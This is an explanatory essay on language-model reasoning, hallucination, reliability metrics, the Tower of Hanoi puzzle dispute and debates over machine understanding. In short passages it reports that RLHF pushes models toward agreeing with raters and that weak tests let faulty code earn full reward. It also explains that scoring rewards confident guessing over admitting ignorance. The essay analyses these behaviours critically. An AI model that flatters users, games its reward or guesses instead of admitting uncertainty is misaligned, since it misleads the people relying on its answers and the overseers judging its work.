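# Can language models reason reliably and interpret documents, and where is human judgement needed?

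## How language models read and answer, and what reliable means

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given some words, it calculates which words are likely to come next, and by repeating that calculation it can produce an essay, a piece of software or the answer to a question. People now use these programs to solve mathematical problems, summarise news, check scientific papers and read contracts, and some lawyers use them to prepare court filings. These uses raise three separate questions that people often confuse: whether an answer is correct, whether it came from anything that deserves to be called reasoning or understanding, and who is responsible if it is wrong. A model can produce a correct answer without reasoning, and somebody is still responsible for acting on an answer even when it is correct and well reasoned.

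### From prediction to answers

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the sequence, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. In pretraining, the first stage of a model's development, engineers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters (the numbers inside it, some 600 billion of them in the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3) so that it assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. Any facts or rules of grammar the model contains come from regularities in this text, since nobody enters them by hand.

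A model at this stage continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions well, so developers train it further. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains the model to produce more of the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Raters prefer answers that agree with them, a known weakness of the method that *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists among the sources of false output.

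Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the rater with a program that checks answers. Developers collect problems that can be checked this way, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as mathematics, computer code, formal logic, games, and factual questions that a database can settle. The model attempts each problem, the program marks the attempts right or wrong, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make text like the successful attempts more probable. For many mathematical problems, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as simple but brittle, because a correct answer in an unexpected format can be marked wrong. It is more worrying when the program rewards a wrong answer, as when faulty code earns the full reward because the tests are too weak to catch its faults.

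This kind of training improves more than formatting. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared four runs of reinforcement learning on a small model, two of them with verifiable rewards. The score on a standard set of mathematics problems rose from 71.6% to between 77.6% and 81.0%. Most of the gain came from fewer answers with errors in the working, down from 26.6% to about 20–22%. Gains on mathematics and code hardly depended on which prompts the training used, but the quality of open-ended writing, which no program can mark, depended much more on how the training went.

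The intermediate text that a model writes between the question and its answer is called the chain of thought. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* traces it to 2022, when researchers found that models did better on simple logic and arithmetic if the prompt contained examples of written-out reasoning, or just an instruction to think step by step. Writing out steps may help because each token that the model writes becomes part of the input for the next prediction. To work out 27 × 14, a model that has already written 27 × 10 = 270 and 27 × 4 = 108 only has to add the two results, which is easier than producing 378 at once. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, write such steps without prompting because their developers trained them to. The developers did not have to script the steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the Chinese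 company DeepSeek started from a base model and used reinforcement learning to strengthen whatever patterns of working led to right answers.

### Documents in the context window, and hallucination

A model's answer draws on its parameters, the numerical values set during training, and on its context window, the text it can process at once. The context window includes the conversation so far and any document the user pastes into it, such as a contract. If the relevant text is too long, or the user does not have it, developers can add retrieval, in which a search program finds passages in a collection of documents and places them in the window before the model answers. A model can also use tools by outputting a request, for example to run a calculation or open a web page. Other software carries out the request and adds the result to the window as text. A model with tools and permission to take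 many steps in a row is called an agent.

Giving a model the right document makes a good answer more likely but doesn't guarantee one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word was in the question and has only one D. This is a small example of hallucination, which is content that a model presents as fact or quotation but that has no basis in the source or the world. Researchers call a hallucination intrinsic when it contradicts the text that the user supplied, and extrinsic when it contradicts the training data or outside reality. In an extrinsic example, the same researchers asked the model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn.

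Why would a program trained on mostly true sentences produce false ones? Kalai and colleagues answer by comparing two tasks, generating valid statements and sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Any language model can do the sorting after a fashion, if one counts as valid every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. They then prove a lower bound on the errors of a pretrained model:

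err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is erroneous, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of statements the model would misclassify as valid or invalid in a test with equal numbers of each. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements that look plausible, and δ measures miscalibration, which tends to be small after pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern that would help the model classify them, so err_iiv is large. Each person also has 364 wrong dates and only one right one, so the subtracted terms are small. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays. The bound holds even if every sentence in the training text is true, and the analysis also covers models that use reasoning and retrieval.

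This does not mean that hallucination is unavoidable. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors of this kind, and later training could in principle teach a model to write it when appropriate. Kalai and colleagues argue that this has not happened enough because of how models are scored. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Guessing a random date then has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while abstaining has none, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that abstains when unsure. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above one half. Xu and colleagues (2024), whose work *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* also reviews, conclude that no language model can be free of hallucination across all inputs.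 But they define hallucination as any mismatch with a function that gives the true answer, so an honest "I don't know" would presumably count too.

### Reasoning, and four senses of interpretation

Reasoning means reaching a conclusion by steps that follow from one another. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) distinguish formal reasoning, which manipulates symbols by explicit rules, from the informal judgements of everyday life. They note that researchers usually assess both from a model's outputs on tasks designed to test them.

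A correct answer does not prove that any reasoning took place. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, by a method that fails on almost every other fraction. A model may likewise have seen the question in training, or learned a shortcut that happens to work on the test. Written steps are evidence of a sounder method, but researchers have argued over how good that evidence is since Apple's puzzle experiments of 2025. How a model reached its answer matters even to someone who only needs the answer, because a shortcut may fail on new problems where a sound method would still work. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that a system should apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not one calls that reasoning.

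"Interpreting a document" is an even looser phrase that covers at least four activities. Suppose a town council publishes a report on a scheme that pays for flood barriers.

- **Finding a stated fact.** Page 12 gives the number of houses that received barriers, and a resident wants to know it.
- **Combining facts.** The resident wants the cost per house, and has to divide a total on page 40 by the number on page 12, having noticed that the total also covers some work on the town's drains.
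- **Judging whether the text's claims are supported.** The report concludes that the barriers prevented damage. If the winter was dry and the houses without barriers stayed dry too, its figures do not show that.
- **Deciding what an unclear text should mean.** The rules promise money to households "at serious risk" and never define the phrase. Does a house that flooded once in thirty years qualify?

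A model might do well at one of these and badly at another, so the claim that it "can interpret documents" is vague unless we know which one is meant. The answers also have to be checked in different ways. The resident can check a stated fact by turning to page 12. Checking the cost per house takes a little arithmetic and some care about what the total includes. Judging the council's conclusion requires knowledge from outside the report, such as what a fair comparison looks like and perhaps how much rain fell that winter. The resident can't settle the meaning of "serious risk" by looking it up. Competent readers can disagree about it even after seeing all the evidence, and the decision's authority depends partly on the standing of whoever makes it. Training with verifiable rewards is easiest to apply where answers are easy to check, so models are likely to be strongest there.

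### What reliable means

Reliability is how consistently a system is right across repeated runs, altered wording and unfamiliar cases. An average score does not capture it. For example, two models could each average 90% over ten runs of the same 100 questions. One might fail the same ten questions in every run, while the other fails at random, with a one-in-ten chance of error on every question in each run.

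| | Model with fixed errors | Model with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 90% | 90% |
| Questions right in all ten runs | 90 | about 35 |
| Questions right in at least one run | 90 | practically all 100 |
| Questions right by majority vote of the ten runs | 90 | practically all 100 |

The figure of 35 comes from raising 0.9 to the tenth power, which gives 0.349. Researchers write pass^k for the share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed, and pass@k for the share on which at least one does. Reporting only pass@k can make the model with random errors look almost perfect.

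Whether fixed errors are better than random ones depends on whether the user knows where they occur. A user who knows which ten questions the model gets wrong can give those to a person and rely on the model for the other 90. Without that knowledge, the user gets no warning, because asking again produces the same wrong answer. Random errors can be noticed by repeating the question, and taking a vote over several runs removes most of them, though this means running the model several times. Real systems make both kinds of error. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the evaluation organisation METR, looked at an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

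*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, drawing on aviation and nuclear engineering. Its score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The model with fixed errors would score 1 and the model with random errors 0.64. Robustness is whether performance survives harmless changes, such as a customer writing "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Safety covers how often an agent breaks its constraints and how much harm follows. The researchers leave safety out of their overall score because a good average could hide a rare disaster.

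Predictability has two parts that are easy to confuse, calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. It discriminates well if its right answers carry higher confidence than its wrong ones. Either model in the table could give every answer 90% confidence and be perfectly calibrated, but this would not help anyone find the errors. A human reviewer with limited time needs discrimination to choose which answers to check.

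Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two collections, one of customer-service requests and one of general research errands. Accuracy rose considerably over those 24 months, but reliability rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the errands. Calibration improved noticeably, but discrimination on the errands did not, and in some of the newest models it got worse. Two collections are a narrow base, and the researchers tried only one software set-up on each, so the models might have done better with a different one. Even so, the researchers seem right to conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable where nobody does.

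The length of task a model can handle depends on the success rate required. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a given probability. In December 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model's time horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%.

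### What models can do as of December 2026

Models have since improved greatly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam uses METR's chart to put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of early 2026, at four hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, OpenAI reports 72.6%. AI systems have also proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. Results in daily work are lower and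 more uneven than most test scores suggest. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents in October completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs and 25% of the work of writing code for the systems that serve models to users. METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that when models designed new evaluations of AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

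## The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move ten discs, the player moves the top nine to the spare peg, moves the largest disc across, and then moves the nine on top of it. Moving nine works the same way with eight, and so on down to one. The method is the same for any number of discs, but each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs need at least 2^n − 1 moves. That is seven moves for three discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

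In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that leading reasoning models could no longer reliably solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle once it had about eight discs. Software can check every move, so there was little dispute about whether an answer was right. People disagreed about why the models failed, and whether a program that fails at such a simple procedure can be reasoning when it succeeds at harder tasks.

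### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models on puzzles because they distrusted the usual mathematics tests. Models did worse on the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, than on the 2024 one, although human entrants did better in 2025. The 2024 questions may have been in the models' training data, a problem known as contamination. Puzzles also let researchers raise the difficulty by adding one piece at a time without changing the rules.

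"The Illusion of Thinking" used three puzzles besides the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers face each other along a row with one empty square between them, and must swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over a single checker of the other colour. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of lettered blocks, moving only the top block of a stack.

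The researchers mainly compared models that write out a chain of thought with closely related models that don't. They ran Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its written reasoning switched on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. They also used OpenAI's o3-mini where they needed only final answers, because OpenAI does not reveal its models' full reasoning. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator played through the moves, and an attempt failed if any move was illegal.

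On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used far fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude with reasoning was almost perfect with five discs, and the reasoning models started to fail at seven or eight. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of its eight-disc puzzles and none with nine.

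Two other results are harder to explain than the collapse. The models' chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles got harder, but then shortened near the size at which accuracy collapsed, even though most attempts had plenty of tokens left. This effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. The researchers also put the solution method in the prompt as pseudocode (steps laid out like a computer program), and the models still failed at about the same sizes. Following a method should take much less work than discovering one, so Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps as well as finding them.

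The Tower of Hanoi is the better evidence for that conclusion because its pseudocode specifies every move. The pseudocode for Checker Jumping is only a procedure for trying possible moves and backing up when stuck. The model still has to search for a solution, so a failure there isn't purely a failure to follow instructions.

The number of moves did not predict failure across puzzles. Claude could write out the 31 moves for the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, but it failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. It typically went wrong by the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and therefore in the training data. If they are right, familiarity with the puzzle mattered at least as much as the number of moves.

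### Output limits and impossible crossings

The best-known reply is Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment largely written by Claude Opus, another Anthropic model. One of its objections is correct. In Apple's river-crossing puzzle, the boat held three people whenever there were more than three pairs, which makes the puzzle unsolvable for six or more pairs. The simulator had therefore marked models as failing when they didn't solve impossible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues removed those sizes from a revised version of the paper and pointed out that most of the models were already failing at three pairs.

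Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens. A move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens to write, so a 64,000-token limit allows the 4,095 moves of a 12-disc solution but not the 8,191 moves of a 13-disc one. Apple dropped everything above 12 discs. But the limit can't explain why the models failed at eight discs, where the full solution takes about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that models cut their answers short anyway. One output that Lawsen quotes breaks off after stating that the pattern continues and that the model will stop to keep the answer from getting too long.

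That would explain why a list of moves stops early, but not why it contains an illegal move. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight discs, the first wrong move usually came around the 40th or 50th of 255.

Lawsen then asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, instead of listing all 32,767 moves. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen says there were too few trials for firm statistics. Apple's researchers objected that programs for the Tower of Hanoi are so common that the models had very likely seen them in training. They compared Lawsen's request to a student asking to use software in an integration exam, when the teacher already has the answer and wants to find out what the student understands. Their objection seems fair, but the correct programs do show that the method was available to the models, so the models'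 trouble at eight discs was not due to ignorance of it.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both objections in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the Tower of Hanoi in stages. The model wrote a few moves, and a new prompt then started from the position it had reached, so no single answer had to be long. In ten trials at each size from three to ten discs, Gemini still failed consistently from about eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They had trouble from four discs onward and often moved discs back and forth legally without finishing.

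In River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when a solution existed and the boat held four people. A boat that size allows a simple routine, in which one pair ferries each of the other pairs across and comes back for the next. Nobody is ever separated from their agent, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings. The hard cases were four or five pairs in a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work. Apple's result for large River Crossing puzzles was therefore an artefact of a flawed test, while the Tower of Hanoi failure at eight discs remained after the test was corrected, at least in this one model.

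### How small errors compound

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) suggest why a model that can write a program to solve the puzzle makes mistakes when it writes out the moves. They separate planning, which is deciding what steps to take, from execution, which is carrying them out. They think the models in Apple's experiments had the right plan, since the models followed it correctly for dozens of moves, but failed at execution.

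Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p. The chance of getting t steps in a row right is p^t. To find the length that the model completes half the time, set p^t equal to 0.5 and take logarithms, which gives

t = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per move | 5 discs (31 moves) | 8 discs (255 moves) | 10 discs (1,023 moves) | Moves completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% | 69 |
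| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% | 6,931 |

Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would look like a trivial gain on an ordinary test, but it lets the model work ten times as long. The paper's title refers to this effect, in which progress that seems to be slowing on short tasks may be speeding up on long ones.

The arithmetic also partly explains the collapse. At 99% accuracy per move, the success rate falls from 73% with five discs to 28% with seven and 0.6% with nine, because each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. Gemini still failed when it worked in stages because splitting 255 moves into batches leaves 255 chances to go wrong. A model with a constant error rate of 1% would also make its first mistake at widely varying points. Claude sometimes failed before the 50th move with 12 discs after getting past the 100th with ten, which Shojaee and colleagues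 thought odd, but an early failure on a larger puzzle is weak evidence of anything unusual.

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of being right regardless of what came before, and that the model never recovers from a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested how real models behave on a dull task that required no planning or recall from training. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the best model in this part of the study, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time.

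The model's accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on, which the formula does not allow for. The researchers suspected that earlier mistakes were causing later ones, and tested this by rewriting the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors they planted, the worse the model did at turn 100. Very large models were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but planted errors lowered their accuracy too. It seems that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of errors with more errors. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not have this weakness, perhaps because they worked out each turn afresh without referring to their earlier answers.

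Models could also handle much longer tasks when they wrote out their working. Without intermediate steps, even DeepSeek-V3 could not give the total for more than six words. *Think Fast* (2026) found a similar limit in newer models, which could reliably follow a chain of only five or six links without written steps. In the addition task, with written steps and a required success rate of 80%, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 2,176. If the simple formula held, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. That is better than a model needs to solve the ten-disc puzzle most of the time, but adding numbers is easier than moving discs. A model can add numbers in any order and in groups, whereas each position in the Tower of Hanoi depends on all the moves before it.

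### A million moves without an error

Engineers have long built reliable machines from unreliable parts by repeating work and comparing the results. In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues did this with a language model in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model with no special training in reasoning.

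Ordinary software ran the process, sending the model a new request for each move. Each request contained only the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model replied with one move and the resulting position. Because no request included the earlier conversation, earlier mistakes could not lead to new ones. The software repeated each request until one answer led every other by k votes, then went on to the next move.

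The error rate of such a vote is not hard to work out. Let each vote be right with probability p, and take the worst case, in which all the wrong votes agree with one another. Consider any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer winning. If it contains w wrong votes it must contain w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) · (1 − p)^w. Now change every right vote to a wrong one and every wrong vote to a right one. This gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^w · (1 − p)^(w+k). Divide the first by the second and w drops out, leaving (p / (1 − p))^k. Every sequence that the right answer wins has exactly one mirror image of this kind, so these are also the overall odds in favour of the right answer, and

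P(wrong answer wins) = 1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the odds are 99 to the fourth power, or about 96 million to one. A run of 1,048,575 moves would then be flawless about 99% of the time and would take just over four votes per move on average. With a lead of three votes, the odds fall to about 970,000 to one, and a run would be flawless only about a third of the time. A lead of three was enough for Meyerson and colleagues because their model's error rate on a single move was well below 1%.

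Splitting the task into single moves lets the vote work. A model that gets 99% of moves right almost never writes a correct list of a thousand moves, so if the vote were between complete lists, usually none of them would be correct.

This assumes that errors are independent across votes. If the model tends to make the same mistake whenever it sees a certain position, then p, the chance that a vote is correct, may be below one half for that position, and voting makes a wrong answer more likely. With p = 0.4, requiring a lead of four votes selects the right answer 16% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten selects it less than 2% of the time.

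Meyerson and colleagues expected chance alone to produce at most one or two moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, but they found many more when they accepted every answer. The extra errors came disproportionately from answers that were very long or in the wrong format, so the system discarded such answers and asked again. Even with this filter, one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

This remedy falls short in Checker Jumping. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave several models the best strategy and had them play one move at a time, with the same kind of vote. In the Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini rarely made errors, and they were spread evenly over the moves. In Checker Jumping, most moves were almost always right, but once there were 12 checkers a side, o4-mini failed more than half the time at a few positions. GPT-5.2, at low reasoning effort, had the same trouble at 15.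 One such position is enough to make every run fail. The hard positions mostly differed from model to model, so they are not simply the hard parts of the puzzle, and a vote among different models might avoid some of the errors.

Pushkin and Abbé's solution was to have the model look ahead. When its votes on a move disagreed, the system had it write out eight moves at a time, from both the current position and the previous one, and took the vote from these sequences. A bad move sometimes leads to an obvious contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct itself. With this addition, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 checkers a side in 76% of runs. Voting on isolated moves had failed at that size. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) points to a related cause of repeated failure: at each level of difficulty, a model tends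 to settle into one pattern of play, and it does well or badly depending on whether that pattern is right.

The system's million correct moves are an achievement, but people had written down the strategy and decided what counts as a step, and a conventional program kept track of everything else. Many tasks at work do not come divided into steps that each have one right answer.

### The tests of 2026

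Later experiments have measured how accuracy falls as other kinds of problem get longer. For *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran 6,000 trials on tasks of 5 to 50 steps. In one task, the model had to follow a small grid through a series of rotations and swaps. In another, it had to keep track of seven variables as their values changed. In a third, it had to work out who was allied with whom among ten parties as new alliances and rivalries formed, each of which also affected the friends and enemies of those involved.

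The formula p^t fitted the results well on the first two tasks, but each model's p varied by task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 0.987 on the variables, 0.929 on the grid and 0.863 on the alliances, which correspond to a 50% chance of completing about 53, 9 and 5 steps respectively. Telling the models to write out the full state at every step didn't help. When the researchers checked the models' working against the correct working, they found that 14.5% of right answers followed a wrong step. They tested five models, none of which were reasoning models and all of which were old by the time the results came out.

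Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six more recent models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine puzzles with increasing levels of difficulty. All six solved the first two levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. A model's performance on one puzzle was a poor guide to its performance on another. GPT-5 Pro was far ahead of the rest on Boolean satisfiability, a logic puzzle about making a set of conditions true together, and only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the hardest level of Rubik's Cube.

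Utsho and colleagues argue that a model following an algorithm would get worse gradually, so a sudden collapse points to pattern matching. But errors compound, so a steady error rate per step also produces a sudden collapse when each level requires many more steps than the last. Lawsen's objection still partly applies, because Utsho and colleagues record a "collapse" whenever a model fails to produce a complete and readable answer within its allowance. Some of the collapses may therefore be lists that the model cut short rather than lists containing a wrong move.

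Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that Apple's results were wrong. He attributed them to a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onward do not have the problem. He gave no figures, and added that it would be interesting to revisit the experiments. The puzzle experiments above can't confirm or refute his claim about newer models, because the latest OpenAI model they include is GPT-5.2. Models can now complete much longer tasks, so it would be surprising if the latest ones still failed at eight discs.

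A fair rerun would have to go well beyond eight discs, though. A model that errs once in 100,000 moves would solve ten discs 99% of the time and 15 discs 72% of the time, but would almost never solve 20 unless it noticed and repaired its own mistakes. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, whom Quanta Magazine also interviewed, thinks this is roughly what has happened. In his view, Apple's researchers found how long a series of steps the models could complete with their training, and newer models have extended that limit unevenly, usually without learning the underlying algorithm. Testing whether errors disappear at all lengths, or only at the lengths people have tried, would help distinguish his view from Bubeck's.

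### Slips and misunderstandings

A model can fail to carry out a procedure that it can describe, but it is unclear whether this counts against its reasoning. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, an article in Communications of the ACM that sides with Apple, concedes that many people also go wrong with eight discs. We don't usually conclude that those people can't reason. The article replies that people invented computers to do long and tedious problems. That is a reasonable complaint about a product, but it doesn't show whether the model failed at reasoning or at something else.

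Someone who understands a procedure can still slip by losing their place, but repeatedly making the same illegal move probably means they have misunderstood a rule. Slips are scattered and tend to vanish on a second attempt, while misunderstandings recur in the same place, so the two can be told apart to some extent. The Tower of Hanoi errors in the single-move experiments look mostly like slips, since they were rare, evenly spread and easy to correct by majority vote. This is good evidence for Sinha and colleagues' view that execution is a separate ability, and that failing at it does not show an inability to reason. The errors in Checker Jumping seem to be more than slips, because the model was wrong about the same position most of the time even when it had been given the strategy.

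The successes are ambiguous too. A model that writes a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi may have worked out the solution or may be reproducing one of the many it was trained on, and the puzzle is so well known that we can't tell which. A puzzle with unfamiliar rules would be a better test, as altered exam questions are for mathematics. It would also help to know whether the chain of thought reflects how the model arrives at its moves, which is a separate dispute.

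Someone who needs a thousand exact steps carried out doesn't need this dispute settled first. They can ask the model for a program, test it on cases small enough to check by hand, and run the full task on an ordinary computer. They still have to check that the program follows the right rules, which is quick for a puzzle with three pegs but may be most of the work for a payroll with forty years of exceptions.

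## Understanding and the written steps of reasoning

The puzzle experiments tested whether models can carry out a procedure, but they could not show whether a model understands the words it produces, or whether the steps in its chain of thought produced its answer. Linguists and philosophers have argued about understanding mostly through thought experiments, while computer scientists have tested the written steps more directly, by deleting them, corrupting them or replacing them with dots.

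### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see either island, but it is extremely good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can still pass for B by replying with vague praise, because B used to praise similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has never come across a stick or a bear, and Bender and Koller think it would have nothing useful to say.

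The argument behind the story has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form, such as marks on a page, and what a speaker intends to communicate, which concerns something outside language. To understand an expression is to work out that intention from it.
2. A model trained only to predict text receives only the form.
3. The form does not contain enough information to recover the relation, however much of it there is.
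4. So a model trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller support the third premise with a second example. Suppose someone trains a model on all the Java code on GitHub, without ever running any of it, and then asks the model to execute a program. They call this test ridiculous, because the text of a program does not include what happens when it runs. They admit that programmers often store code with test cases, which pair inputs with the right outputs, and that a learner could get part of the meaning from these. But they think the model's developers would have to build in the ability to recognise the test cases. It isn't clear why this would be necessary, since a model will predict the text of the test cases better if it can work out what the code does, so training pushes it to do this even if nobody points them out.

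Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, dispute the first premise. The octopus can't pick out a coconut, but they deny that picking out objects is what gives words their meaning. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" both mean something, though nobody can point to either. Even postage stamps are defined by their use rather than their appearance. A country could make its stamps of clear glass, and intelligent ants might use scents, but we would still recognise these as stamps if their users paid for them and attached them to letters to have the letters delivered. On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, a word's meaning lies mainly in its connections with other concepts. Text carries a good deal of information about those connections because people draw on their concepts when they write. The octopus then lacks part of the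 meaning of "coconut", much as people who had never heard of H₂O lacked part of the meaning of "water".

One objection is that a web of connections must be tied to the world somewhere. Bender and Koller cite the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's example of someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary and finds only more Chinese. Piantadosi and Hill can answer that a few ties to the world may be enough. They describe experiments in which models trained on text learned much about how colours relate to each other, such as which ones are similar, and could match the words to actual colours after a few examples. But they concede that reference matters for some concepts, and that models don't know the goals and desires behind people's words.

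The second premise also holds less well than it once did. Bender and Koller exempt systems that learn from more than text, for example from photographs paired with descriptions. Many current models also train on images, and on the ratings and automatic checks described earlier, which show whether someone liked an answer or a program ran. It is debatable how much information about the world this training provides, but it is more than the octopus had.

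### A board inside the model

Researchers can test the third premise in a setting simple enough to inspect, such as the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a grid of 64 squares, and each move flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games, each written as a list of the squares played. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. In games outside that data, the model's top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02%.

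Li and colleagues then looked for a representation of the board inside the model. They used a probe, a small program trained to read some fact from a model's internal activity, to identify whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same method on an untrained model. Because a probe can find information that the model never uses, they also edited the activity until the probe read one disc as having a different state. The model's predicted moves then suited the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

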